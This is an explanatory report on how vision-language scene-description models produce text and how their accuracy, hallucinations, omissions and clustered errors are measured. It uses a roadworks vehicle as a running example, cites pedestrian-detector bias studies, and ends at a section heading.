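# Performance guarantees and confidence for scene-description models in safety-relevant settings

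## What do scene-description models do, and where is their output relied on?

A scene-description model is a program that describes the contents of an image or video in text. Given a photograph of a street, it might produce "a worker in an orange vest stands beside a row of cones". Most are now vision-language models (VLMs), neural networks that take images and text as input and produce text. People use the descriptions to search photographs, write up inspections and find out what unattended cameras show. Engineers have also begun to pass them to other machines, which act on them. If a supplier says its model is 95 percent accurate, the buyer has to decide whether that is good enough to act on, which depends partly on how the model produces its descriptions.

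### From pixels to a sentence

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, divides a VLM into three parts: a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. The encoder runs first. In a common design, it cuts the image into small squares. If each square is 16 pixels on a side, a 448 × 448 pixel image gives 28 × 28 = 784 squares. The encoder turns each square into a vector, or list of numbers, and then adjusts every vector according to the others. The vector for a patch of orange can then include information about the vest around it.

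Models differ in how they pass image vectors to the language model. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL models, a small network converts the image vectors, which then enter the language model's input in the same way as word vectors (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). The language model therefore processes one sequence of vectors from both the picture and the user's request, such as "Describe this scene".

It then produces the description one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the request and the text so far. If v stands for the image and the request, and t₁, t₂ and so on for the tokens, the probability of a whole description is a product:

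p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = p(t₁ | v) × p(t₂ | t₁, v) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v)

*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest procedure, in which the program adds the most probable token to the text and runs the calculation again. For example, if the text so far is "A worker is holding a", the model might give "sign" a probability of 0.7, "flag" 0.2 and "shovel" 0.05. The program adds "sign", and every later word then depends partly on it, even if the picture contains no sign.

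A scene-description model generates text one word at a time, with no step that checks the finished sentence against the image. It produces equally grammatical sentences for dark, blurred images and sharp ones. It will write "it is hard to tell" only if its training has made those words probable.

Older captioning networks ran the same loop with much less visual input. *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (Karpathy and Li, 2015) describes a well-known example from Stanford University, which joined an image-recognition network to a recurrent network that carries a running summary from one word to the next. In the 2014 preprint's design, the first network reduces the whole picture to a single vector, which the second receives once, before the first word. The second network then picks words until it picks an end marker, using a vocabulary of 8,791 words for the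 largest of the three photograph collections. A current VLM keeps hundreds of image vectors in its input while it writes, so the twentieth word can draw on the picture as directly as the first.

### The construction worker and the baseball bat

Two captions from the Stanford network became standard examples in talks about the limits of AI. Karpathy and Li put sixteen sample sentences on a public demonstration page, including "construction worker in orange safety vest is working on road" and "a young boy is holding a baseball bat".

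According to press accounts, the second picture shows a baby with a toothbrush. Arati Prabhakar, then director of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, discussed it at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, on 2 May 2016. Route Fifty's *DARPA director clear-eyed and cautious on AI* reports that she acknowledged machines were statistically better than people at identifying images, but said their mistakes were "wrong in ways that no human would ever be wrong". C4ISRNET's *DARPA works to ensure man can trust machine*, published the following year, repeats the story and adds a military example in which a rake in a drone feed is mistaken for an AK-47. Neither article names the network. The link to Stanford comes from Prabhakar's undated slides in *Powerful But Limited*, which show both captions under the words "…but limited" and credit Karpathy and Li.

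John Launchbury, who ran DARPA's Information Innovation Office, used the bat caption again in 2017. In Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, he called systems of this kind "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". The phrase has lasted because it distinguishes overall performance from reliability on a single picture, which one score does not. A network can do very well over thousands of pictures and still produce an absurd sentence about the next one, and nobody can tell from the score which picture that will be.

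Karpathy and Li labelled two of their own sample images as failures. They also reported that 60 percent of the network's sentences appeared in its training data when the program searched over seven candidate sentences at a time, compared with 25 percent without that search. This reliance on familiar sentences could plausibly explain why the network mistook a toothbrush for a baseball bat. A current VLM has a different design and has had far more training, so the old caption is no evidence that it would make the same mistake.

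### What counts as an error

A description usually makes several statements, and some can be right while others are wrong. A *claim* is one checkable statement within a description. The caption about the construction worker contains at least five: there is a person, the person is a construction worker, the person wears a safety vest, the vest is orange, and the person is working on the road. A *hallucination* is a claim about something that is not in the image, such as the bat. A claim can also be wrong about something that is in the image, for example by calling a yellow vest orange.

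An *omission* is something in the image that matters for the task but is missing from the description. No description mentions everything in a picture, so whether a missing detail counts as an omission depends on the task. A caption for a holiday album, for example, can leave out the clouds.

A *dangerous error* is a hallucination, an omission or a wrong claim that would lead to a harmful action or a harmful failure to act. Whether an error is dangerous depends on how the description is used, so nobody can tell from the picture and the sentence alone. For example, a false report that someone is "holding a baseball bat" is funny under a family photograph, but could get someone hurt in a system that sends guards to deal with armed intruders.

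The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the model and answers for the result, is therefore better placed than the supplier to know what happens next. But the supplier may give the deployer little more than a score on a *test set*, a collection of images that the developers kept out of training and for which they have reference answers. *Accuracy* is the share of test cases that the model gets right. Karpathy and Li set aside 5,000 of the 123,000 photographs in their largest collection for testing. On a set of that size, a model with 95 percent accuracy gets 250 cases wrong, and its accuracy is the same whether it misnamed toys or failed to mention people in those cases.

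### Who acts on the text

Uses differ in how easily a person can check the image before acting on its description. On building sites, people can usually do so. *Extracting Worker Unsafe Behaviors from Construction Images Using Image Captioning* (2022) presents an early method that names a worker's job and reports what he is doing, such as whether he wears a helmet, so that managers can record violations automatically. A manager who doubts an entry can open the photograph, but he has no reason to look if the caption leaves out a violation.

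Surveillance is similar, with an operator at a screen. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, lists crowd analysis and threat detection among the possible uses of machine learning in public safety. The report is referring to machine learning in general, but description models would suit this work because they turn hours of footage into text that an operator can search.

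Assistive technology is another application in Vo's survey. A blind person who asks a phone whether the pavement ahead is clear cannot check the answer against the picture.

In driving and robotics, the model's text may go to a machine instead of a person. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (2025) describes research in which VLMs combine camera, lidar and radar data with text, such as a passenger's instructions, to support navigation, planning and high-level driving decisions. The National Academies report also includes household robots that take tasks in ordinary language. Much of this is still research, but these are the uses in which a wrong sentence can most directly have physical consequences.

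### A vehicle at roadworks

For example, a vehicle may come to a stretch of roadworks. A camera photographs each scene, a vision-language model (VLM) describes it, and a control program uses the description to decide whether to proceed. Nobody on board checks the text. The company that operates the vehicle (the deployer) bought the model from a supplier that reports 95 percent accuracy.

Roadworks are hard for models to describe because barriers, signs and vehicles vary from place to place, and temporary rules replace the usual ones. Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues (2024), in *ROADWork Dataset*, collected more than 7,000 images of over 5,000 work zones in 18 US cities, and they stress that no two are truly alike. The vision-language models they tested described the scenes poorly. Further training on the new images helped a good deal, but the models still hallucinated many objects. Those models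 are now old, so the results are a poor guide to how often a current one would fail.

The scenes are still relevant. In one sequence, a worker holds up a STOP sign and turns it to SLOW once a truck has passed. One machine-written description of the sequence mentions a worker with a traffic-control sign on the right side of the road but omits the word on the sign. Ghosh and colleagues obtained that word from a separate text-reading program. Every claim the description makes about the worker could be correct, and it would still lack the word the vehicle needs to determine whether to stop or proceed slowly.

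The definitions apply to this vehicle's errors as follows. If the description calls an orange vest yellow, it is wrong, but nothing happens. If it reports SLOW when the sign reads STOP, the vehicle drives into a closed lane, perhaps towards an oncoming truck. If it leaves out a worker kneeling behind a barrel, the vehicle may hit him. If it hallucinates a barrier, the vehicle stops for no reason, which is a nuisance on an empty street but a hazard on a fast road with traffic behind.

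Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues (2026) report in *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* that US construction zones saw about 101,000 crashes and 899 deaths in 2023. A pedestrian hit by a car at 40 miles per hour has about a 20 percent chance of survival, compared with roughly 90 percent at 20 miles per hour. The paper's system combines an object detector with a network that scores how well an image matches a phrase, and it also reads temporary speed limits. It does not write sentences. On 35 minutes of driving, 95.45 percent of the speed limits it reported were correct, but it found 53.85 percent of the limits present. These percentages are consistent with 21 correct readings, one false one and 18 missed limits. The first figure is accurate, but quoted alone it would leave out that the system missed nearly half the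 limits.

A correct description does not guarantee a correct decision. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *WorkDrive* that driving VLMs can detect cones and barriers and still fail to connect them to the right manoeuvre, because they reason from familiar features such as lane markings instead. Training a model on explanations that link roadwork objects to driving decisions reduced the average error in its predicted path by 9 percent. So the operator needs assurance about the decision as well as the description, which still matters because a decision based on a false description is unlikely to be right except by luck.

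Safety engineers normally ask for far better than 95 percent. In October 2025, George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania who chaired the National Academies committee, said that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97 percent, while in safety-critical systems "we'd like errors of 10⁻⁹" (Frueh 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the same committee, said in the same piece that machine learning has generally looked at average-case accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case, above all where a system might hit a pedestrian or a worker.

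If the vehicle receives one description a second, an error rate of 5 percent means an average of three wrong descriptions a minute. An error rate of 10⁻⁹ per description means one about every 32 years of continuous driving. The comparison is rough because Pappas gave no unit for his figure and most of those three errors a minute would probably be harmless. But even if only one wrong description in a thousand is dangerous, the rate of dangerous errors is 5 in 100,000, which is 50,000 times higher than 10⁻⁹. Demonstrating the lower rate would take far more scenes than an ordinary test set contains.

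## What does "95 percent accurate" mean for a sentence about an image?

A supplier that reports 95 percent accuracy may have counted matching words, invented objects, true claims, answers to questions or whole descriptions. Evaluators have used all of these, and one model can get very different scores depending on which is counted. Descriptions are harder to score than multiple-choice answers because there is no single correct description of an image. Ten people looking at the same roadworks would write ten different sentences, and all ten could be true.

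### Matching words against a reference

The oldest method compares the model's words with a person's. In the photograph collections that Karpathy and Li used, paid workers had written five sentences about each picture, and these *reference captions* served as the answer key. BLEU, a score that researchers took over from machine translation, measures how many of the model's words and phrases also appear in the references. The usual version, BLEU-4, works out the matching share for single words (p₁) and for runs of two, three and four words (p₂, p₃, p₄), then combines them:

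BLEU-4 = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

A further factor lowers the score of captions that are shorter than the reference.

Suppose the reference is "a worker in an orange vest holds a sign that reads STOP", and the model writes the same sentence with SLOW at the end, an error that sends the vehicle into a closed lane. The model's sentence still scores 0.90, because it matches the reference on 11 of 12 words, 10 of 11 two-word runs, 9 of 10 three-word runs and 8 of 9 four-word runs. A model that wrote "a man in a hi-vis jacket is showing a STOP sign" would describe the scene correctly but score zero, because its sentence has no two-word run in common with the reference. Some versions of the formula add a small correction that would lift this score slightly above zero.

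Later scores were designed to capture more of a caption's meaning. CIDEr also compares runs of words, but gives more weight to those that are rare in the collection, so "orange vest" counts for more than "in a". SPICE turns each caption into a *scene graph*, a list of objects, their attributes and the relations between them, such as "vest: orange" and "worker, holding, sign". It then compares the lists, so word order matters much less.

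CLIPScore needs no reference captions. It uses CLIP, a network that converts pictures and texts into vectors and gives similar vectors to a picture and a text that belong together. The more similar the vectors, the higher the score. This works tolerably well for short captions, but *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIPScore with more than 6,000 human votes on which of two long descriptions was better and found that it failed entirely.

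Researchers have long had doubts about word matching. In *Room for improvement in automatic image description*, van Miltenburg and Elliott (2017) checked a then-leading model's descriptions by hand and found only 20 percent free of errors. They then corrected the most common types of error, such as wrong genders, one at a time. Correcting each type raised BLEU by 0.2 to 1 point out of 100, so a developer who looked only at the score would hardly have noticed the improvement.

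The results for current models are no better. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) had six recent models describe 196 short video clips. Trained reviewers either accepted each model's one-paragraph overview as written or corrected it. Given a random pair of one accepted and one corrected overview, BLEU-4 scores the accepted one higher 51 percent of the time, which is about chance. A score like CIDEr does so 53 percent of the time.

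In safety scenes, scoring captions by word matching can favour one that says the opposite of the truth. For *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected about 12,000 images of building sites, roads and other hazardous places, with captions that list what is missing, such as the guard on an angle grinder. They deleted words like "no" and "not" from these reference captions, so that each missing safeguard was described as present, and scored the result against the originals. The reversed captions scored 72 out of 100 on BLEU-4 and 95 on SPICE, while no model they tested scored above 43 on either.

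Image-text similarity also handles negation poorly. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026) examines a danger signal for simulated robots, computed by comparing the camera image with captions of safe scenes. The signal persisted when the researchers negated those captions, and it was stronger when the hazards were far away. In the few set-ups they tested, the signal seems to have depended on the general look of the scene. Word-matching scores still appear in new work. *RubiCap* (2026) reports BLEU and two similar scores "for completeness" but warns that they correlate weakly with human judgement.

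### Counting objects that are not there

A hallucination rate does not depend on anyone's wording. The best-known one is CHAIR, from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). It starts from photographs in which people have already marked and named the objects. A program picks out the object words in a caption and looks for them among the objects in the picture. It then calculates two rates:

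CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = sentences with a hallucinated object ÷ all sentences

Evaluators now usually calculate CHAIRₛ over whole captions. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) uses a common setup in which the model receives 500 photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, each with the request "Describe this image in detail."

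One of the two rates can improve while the other gets worse. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) ran CHAIR on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, and on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. The older model hallucinated 14.0 percent of the objects it mentioned and the newer one 9.5 percent. But 57.8 percent of the newer model's captions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 50.0 percent of the older model's, probably because the newer model's captions were more than three times as long.

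This was partly due to errors by the program, which matches words against a fixed list. Of the 440 hallucinations it counted for Qwen3-VL-8B, 127 were miscounts. For example, it counted the colour orange as a fruit and the dog in "no dog" as a dog. Without the miscounts, the newer model hallucinated about half as often per object as the older one (7.2 percent against 13.7), but almost as many of its captions contained a hallucination (46.0 percent against 49.4).

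CHAIR covers only objects, so a wrong colour, action or word on a sign does not change the score. An invented object also leaves the score unchanged if it is not on the program's list, and COCO's 80 object types include people and trucks but not traffic cones or barriers.

POPE asks the model questions instead of having it describe the image. As *Paying More Attention to Image* (2024) explains, the questions take the form "Is there a <object> in the image?" When the object is absent, it may be one chosen at random, one that is common throughout the collection, or one that tends to appear alongside things in the picture, as a fork might with a plate. The answers are easy to mark, and the result is an ordinary accuracy figure.

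But answering questions is a different task from describing a scene. When Wang and Lai asked models separately about objects they had hallucinated in their captions, the models answered that between 44 and 62 percent of those objects were absent. A model can therefore answer correctly that there is no barrier and still include one in its description. Cheng and colleagues also found that POPE scores barely distinguished good describers from bad ones.

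### Checking the content

Newer tests look at individual facts. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *CAPEval*, start from long human descriptions of 300 images and break each one into a checklist of single facts. A *judge model*, a language model that does the marking, reads a candidate caption and labels each fact as right, wrong or not mentioned. The evaluators then calculate two scores:

Share mentioned = (right + wrong) ÷ all facts on the checklist

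Share right = right ÷ (right + wrong)

The first score falls when the caption leaves out checklist items, and the second falls when it gets items wrong. Both scores cover only items on the checklist, so inventing a barrier that isn't on the list lowers neither.

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a description can replace the picture. One model describes an image, and a language model answers about 50 multiple-choice questions using only the description. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none. On most questions the language model can also choose "cannot answer from the caption", which earns slightly more than the average random guess. A description that omits a fact therefore scores better than one that misleads the language model. *CycleCap* (2026) uses a similar test, CapsBench, along with CAPability, which checks nine aspects of an image,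 including number, colour and spatial relations.

Both main tests depend on a language model to read the text, and the evidence on machine marking is mixed. Cheng and colleagues built an automatic test in which a judge model compares captions in pairs, and its ranking of models had a 94.3 percent correlation with the human ranking. Khedia and colleagues asked a judge model to list the defects in each caption and found that the count separated accepted from rejected overviews only slightly better than chance, at 56 percent. The tasks differed, but the results are compatible. A ranking averages over hundreds of images, so many of the judge's mistakes can cancel out, which doesn't happen when someone needs to know whether one particular caption is right.

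The table gives the best results that these studies report.

| Test | What the score counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Khedia and colleagues | Video overviews that reviewers accepted as written | 72.7% (Qwen3.8-Max) |
| Yang and colleagues | Questions answered from the description, with part credit for "cannot answer" | 90.3% (GPT-5) |
| Liu and colleagues | Checklist facts mentioned; mentioned facts that were right | 68.5%; 86.1% (Qwen3-VL-32B, best open model) |
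| Jiang, Wang and colleagues | Missing safety objects that the model named | 45.4% (Claude Opus 4.8, best without extra training) |

The *CaptionQA* result dates from November 2025, and newer models may well do better. In the video test, the four leading models scored within three points of one another, so the top model's lead could be chance. That test included no model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, each of these figures could be called the accuracy of a scene-description model, and they range from 45 to 90 percent.

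### One wrong word in ten claims

The roadworks show how far apart the measures can be on a single description. A worker is holding up a STOP sign, and the model writes:

"A worker in an orange vest is standing to the left of the lane. He is holding a sign that reads SLOW. A row of cones and a white truck are behind him."

This description contains ten claims: there is a worker, he is wearing a vest, the vest is orange, he is standing to the left of the lane, he is holding a sign, the sign reads SLOW, there are cones behind him, the cones are in a row, there is a truck behind him, and the truck is white. Nine of them are true, but the word on the sign is wrong, and that error is dangerous.

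The description is 90 percent accurate if each claim is scored separately, but it fails if the whole description has to be right. It gets a perfect score for hallucinated objects, because the worker, vest, sign, cones and truck are all in the picture, although the standard CHAIR program might count the "orange" in "orange vest" as a hallucinated fruit.

Even the 90 percent depends on how the evaluator divides the text into claims. Someone who counts "a worker in an orange vest", "a row of cones" and "a white truck" as one claim each would find six claims, five of them right, for an accuracy of 83 percent. If the model added ten true claims about the trees and the sky to the original ten, its accuracy would rise to 95 percent, with 19 of 20 claims right, but the vehicle would still drive into the closed lane.

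### Ten claims at 95 percent each

Suppose the supplier's figure does refer to claims, so that each claim has a 95 percent chance of being right. If errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one claim makes a mistake in another no more or less likely, the chance that all ten claims in a description are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If each claim in a description has a 95 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, about four in ten descriptions with ten claims would contain at least one error. With 30 claims, only 21 percent of descriptions would be free of error. For 95 percent of ten-claim descriptions to be entirely right, each claim would need to be right about 99.5 percent of the time.

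Errors in a description are unlikely to be independent, since each word the model writes depends partly on the words before it. At one extreme, all the errors would fall in the same descriptions, so 95 percent of descriptions would be perfect and 5 percent would be wrong in every claim. At the other extreme, no description would contain more than one error, and only half would be perfect. All of these cases have the same claim accuracy and the same average of half an error per description, so the supplier's figure is not enough to tell them apart.

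The video study suggests that errors cluster. Besides the overview, each model wrote a timeline that divided the clip into short windows, and reviewers judged each window separately. Among the 250 timelines with exactly four windows, Khedia and colleagues found 107 with no rejected windows and 34 with all four rejected. If errors had been independent, they would have expected 54 and 4.

Rejections may cluster within a clip because one misreading affects several windows. In one clip, a person was wiping a tiled wall with both hands. Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook the hands for two people, then described them twisting a cloth together. Reviewers rejected all three windows of its timeline. But difficult clips and strict reviewers would also produce clusters, and the study could not separate these explanations.

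When errors cluster, more of the descriptions the vehicle receives are entirely right than the 60 percent figure suggests, but the wrong ones contain more errors. Clustering also makes it less useful for a control program to check claims in the same description for consistency, because one misreading can make them all wrong but still consistent with each other.

### What the description leaves out

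Suppose a second worker is kneeling behind a barrel at the roadworks and the description does not mention him. Claim accuracy is still 90 percent, the hallucination rate is still zero, and the description as a whole already counted as wrong, so none of the three scores changes. Claim accuracy and CHAIRᵢ are both fractions of what the model wrote, so omissions do not affect them. BLEU and CIDEr are little better, because they penalise an omission only if a reference caption mentions the missing thing.

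To count omissions, an evaluator has to list beforehand what the description should contain. *CAPEval* does this with a checklist for general content. The best open model mentioned 68.5 percent of the listed facts and got 86.1 percent of those right, so it described roughly 59 percent of the facts correctly. A supplier could truthfully publish only the 86.1 percent figure, which doesn't count the facts the model left out.

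*CaptionQA* also measures the loss, by comparing a model's answers from an image with answers from its own description of that image. GPT-5 answered about 98 percent of the questions correctly from the image and around 9 points fewer from its description. In scenes chosen for robotics, the score fell by 13.8 points for GPT-5 and 29.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models could often extract the information from the image but had left it out of the description. Longer descriptions helped up to a point, but going from about 320 words to 470 made almost no difference.

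In the safety study, commercial models named between 29 and 45 percent of the missing safety objects, although 75 to 92 percent of what they did name was correct. These figures are uncertain because GPT-4o drafted the lists of missing objects before people reviewed them, and a safety inspector might have listed different ones. Jiang, Wang and colleagues also propose their own score and report that it agrees well with human judgement, but GPT-4o supplied those judgements.

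*When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) offers similar evidence. It tested whether giving three models captions of the images would make their responses safer. Two did not improve and the third improved only slightly, apparently because the risks often lay in small visual details that the captions left out.

Efforts to reduce hallucination can increase omissions, since a model that mentions less will invent less. Wang and Lai built a system that blocks doubtful objects while the model is writing. At its stricter setting for Qwen3-VL-8B, it cut hallucinations (excluding miscounts) from 313 to 14, but the captions also named 15 percent fewer of the objects present. Judged by CHAIR alone, the system would look near-perfect. For this reason, *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) counts missing facts separately, on 160 images with human descriptions, to check whether a model with fewer hallucinations has become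 more accurate or merely more cautious.

### A vest and a child

Even a good checklist normally gives each item one point, however much that item matters for safety. Two models can both get 95 out of 100 facts about the roadworks right even if one makes five mistakes about the colour of vests, while the other makes four and fails to mention a child at the edge of the road.

Some evaluations grade errors by severity, though not by harm. Khedia and colleagues call a caption critical if reviewers had to rewrite at least one window of it almost completely. Muse Spark 1.2 ranked second on accuracy but last on this measure, with 16.3 percent of its captions critical, compared with 5.8 percent for Qwen3.8-Max. The measure is useful to an editor, but the most dangerous error at the roadworks would not count as critical, because changing SLOW to STOP alters only one word. *MiSCHiEF* (2026) builds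 a benchmark from pairs of captions that differ by no more than three words, such as a man drinking soda and a man drinking gasoline.

People's ratings of image descriptions don't measure how much harm a mistake could cause. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, asked 25 students to rate the quality of descriptions, each with one deliberate mistake. When the students could see the picture, they gave about 33 points out of 100 if the colour of someone's clothing was wrong and about 53 if the person's age was wrong. GPT-4o rated the two mistakes about equally. A wrong colour is easy to notice, but a driver would care more about age, because a child is more likely than an adult to run into the road.

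Judge models also apply the priorities in their instructions. One marking prompt in *ClaimDiff-RL* includes the instruction "Penalize hallucination more than omission". That is reasonable for captions in general, but the priority should be reversed for a vehicle on an otherwise empty street, where failing to mention a worker is far worse than inventing a barrier.

*SafeCap* (2026) comes closer to judging a caption by its consequences. One model sees an image and answers a question about it, another answers from the caption alone, and a judge checks whether both recognised the same risk. A caption that omits the hazard should fail. But if neither model recognises the risk and neither gives unsafe advice, the caption passes.

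A deployer could instead give each type of error a weight according to the harm it would do and add up the results:

penalty = sum of (weight × number of errors of that type)

With a weight of 1 for a vest colour and 1,000 for a missed child, the two models' penalties are 5 and 1,004. But any single total allows trade-offs that nobody would accept. A model could get 1,000 more vest colours right, miss one more child, and keep the same penalty. It is safer to report each kind of dangerous error separately, as a share of the times it could have happened. For missed children, that is the share of all children present that the model failed to mention.

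## Why do errors gather on particular kinds of scene?

Suppose a supplier tests two models on the same 1,000 roadside scenes, 20 of which contain a worker in reflective gear. The first model describes all 20 of those scenes wrongly, along with 30 others. The second also makes 50 errors, but its errors are spread evenly, so it fails on about one of the 20. Both models score 95 percent, but a vehicle could not rely on the first to describe such a worker correctly.

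A *slice* is a subset of inputs that share a feature, such as all scenes with a worker in reflective clothing. If slices don't overlap and together make up the whole test set, the overall score is their weighted average. With w for a slice's share of the test set and a for the model's accuracy on it,

overall accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

For the first system this is 0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 0.969 = 0.95. The zero barely lowers the score because its weight is only 0.02. A system can score 95 percent and still fail on every scene in any one slice that makes up 5 percent of the test set or less. Even at 99 percent, all ten errors could fall on scenes with workers in reflective gear, and half of those scenes would be wrong.

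Bad luck can't plausibly explain the first system's record. If every scene had an independent 5 percent chance of error, the chance of all 20 going wrong would be 0.05²⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁶. The scenes must have something in common that the model handles badly, which can happen in several known ways.

### Words that usually go together

The text that a vision-language model has already written favours some next words over others, whatever the picture shows. This tendency is the model's *language prior*. It explains how a child with a raised, stick-like object could end up with a baseball bat. The rule for combining the two kinds of evidence is

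odds of "bat" against "toothbrush" = odds from the text × how much better the picture fits "bat"

Suppose that, in the training captions, "a young boy is holding a" is followed by "baseball bat" 40 times as often as by "toothbrush", but the boy in a new picture is holding a toothbrush. If the picture is a sharp close-up, it might fit "toothbrush" 400 times better than "baseball bat", which makes "toothbrush" more likely by ten to one. If it is blurred or taken from a distance, it might fit "toothbrush" only ten times better, and "baseball bat" is then more likely by four to one. These numbers are invented, and a network doesn't combine the two ratios as a separate step, but training it to predict the next word pushes its probabilities towards the same result.

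Errors of this kind should therefore be more common where the picture is unclear and the true object is unusual for its setting. Similar errors occur with objects that often appear together. Once a model has written "a row of orange cones", it is more likely to write "barrier", whether or not there is one.

The effect is easiest to see in a text-only example. Stadelmann's *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* describes a language model's answer to a question about a surgeon. The question states that the surgeon is the boy's father and then asks who the surgeon is to the boy. The model answered that the surgeon was his mother. That is the right answer to a well-known riddle that the question resembles, and the model's training data presumably included many copies of the riddle. This is a single example, but it shows that a familiar pattern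 can override an explicit statement in the question.

For pictures, the best evidence is Wang and Lai's finding that when models were asked directly about objects they had hallucinated in captions, they answered that about half were absent. The models therefore probably had the information needed to avoid many of these errors, and the text may have led them to mention the objects anyway. The test can't measure how much of the problem the language prior caused.

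The prior is also useful. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, argued that vision systems built on machine learning lacked "top-down" reasoning, in which expectations fill in what the senses miss. For example, a driver can recognise a stop sign partly hidden by a branch. The language part of a current model can do something similar, such as completing a half-hidden "ST" as "STOP". But it may fill in the word that was most common in training when the hidden word is different. At the roadworks, if most workers beside a lane in the training pictures hold SLOW signs, the model may read a blurred STOP sign as SLOW.

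### Different pictures with nearly the same code

The language model works only from the encoder's vectors, so if two different scenes produce nearly the same vectors, no later step can reliably tell them apart. Suppose one picture shows a worker facing the traffic and another shows him facing away. If their vectors and the request are identical, the model assigns the same probabilities to every description. A system that always picks the most probable word then describes both pictures the same way, so it is wrong about the worker's direction in at least one picture of each such pair, or at least half the pictures overall.

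The way developers train encoders makes such collisions likely. Many vision-language models use an encoder from a network such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. If people would caption both pictures "a road worker with a sign", nothing in that training rewards the encoder for recording which way he faces. The training favours details that captions usually mention, such as the kind of place and the main objects. Developers can recover some of the missing detail by training the encoder further or by using tasks that depend on position and direction.

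This may be why the danger signal for simulated robots in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* was stronger when the hazards were far away. The vectors seem to have recorded the setting better than the hazard. That signal was a single similarity score, so a full description model may extract more from an encoder than it did.

Conversely, a change that hardly matters to a person can have a large effect on the machine. Cummings describes an experiment in which four black and white stickers on a stop sign made a vision program read it as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit. That experiment dates from 2017 and used a sign classifier, so it is weak evidence of how easily stickers would fool a current vision-language model. The experimenters also chose the stickers to cause the error, and ordinary dirt on a sign would rarely have such a precise effect.

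### Small and half-hidden people

A vehicle has to detect people while they are still far away and small in the image. *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a dataset of road images for testing detectors, uses a US rule under which a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour must detect a pedestrian at least 50 metres ahead to have time to brake. At that distance, a child about one metre tall is 16.5 or 23.3 pixels high in images from the new dataset's two sensors, and 11.9 pixels high in an older dataset from the camera maker FLIR.

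An encoder that cuts the picture into squares 16 pixels wide could fit the child, who is 11.9 pixels tall, into one square along with whatever is behind the child. The encoder initially represents that square as a single vector. If the system first shrinks the photograph to half its width and height, the child is only about six pixels tall. Models that accept larger images lose less detail, but they take longer to run, which matters in a moving vehicle.

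Partial hiding, or *occlusion*, removes information in a similar way. If only a helmet and one shoulder are visible above a barrel, the picture contains weak evidence for a person and strong evidence for a barrel. The model then relies more on its language prior, which favours a barrel with nobody behind it because most barrels are like that. Together, these factors make the description likely to omit a worker kneeling behind the barrel.

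Most measurements of how size and posture affect errors come from tests of *pedestrian detectors*, programs that draw a box around each person in an image. Detectors are easier to score than description models because each person is either found or missed. Their error rates do not apply to description models, because detectors don't write sentences, but a description model has to find the same people in similar images.

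The audit *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) reported that leading detectors performed clearly worse on children. The largest follow-up, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four public collections. Two annotators judged from appearance whether each pedestrian was an adult or a child, and an arbitrator settled disagreements, which gave 19,524 adults and 591 children. A person counted as detected if the overlap between the detector's box and the correct box covered more than half of the two boxes' combined area.

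In the revised version of the study, the eight detectors missed an average of 24 percent of adults and 44 percent of children, and all eight did significantly worse on children. The study labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and either barely hidden or fully visible, so these figures leave out the hardest cases.

The results for Cascade R-CNN, one of the better detectors, are close to the example at the start of this section. It missed 5.1 percent of adults and 26.6 percent of children. Because only 3 percent of the pedestrians were children, it found about 94 percent of all pedestrians. If it had missed every child, that figure would have fallen only to about 92 percent.

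Li and colleagues think the likely reason is that children take up smaller boxes. Undetected people also tended to have small boxes. However, that comparison does not separate size from other differences, such as body proportions or the small number of children in training images.

The study's other well-known result no longer holds in the revised version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The first version, whose title stated the result, reported that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians more often than light-skinned ones, by 7.5 percentage points. In the revision, the average gap was 0.44 points in the other direction and was not statistically significant. The gap for children barely changed, from 19.7 points to 20.1.

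GovTech's *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color* reported the early figures for both groups. Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, says in it that carmakers probably have the same problems because they usually build on the same open-source systems. Zhang was inferring this, because the team had no access to carmakers' software. A spokesperson for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, replied that its cars use other sensors besides cameras. That is a fair reason not to apply the percentages to a Waymo car, but a description model that receives only camera images lacks that protection.

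### Familiar things in rare combinations

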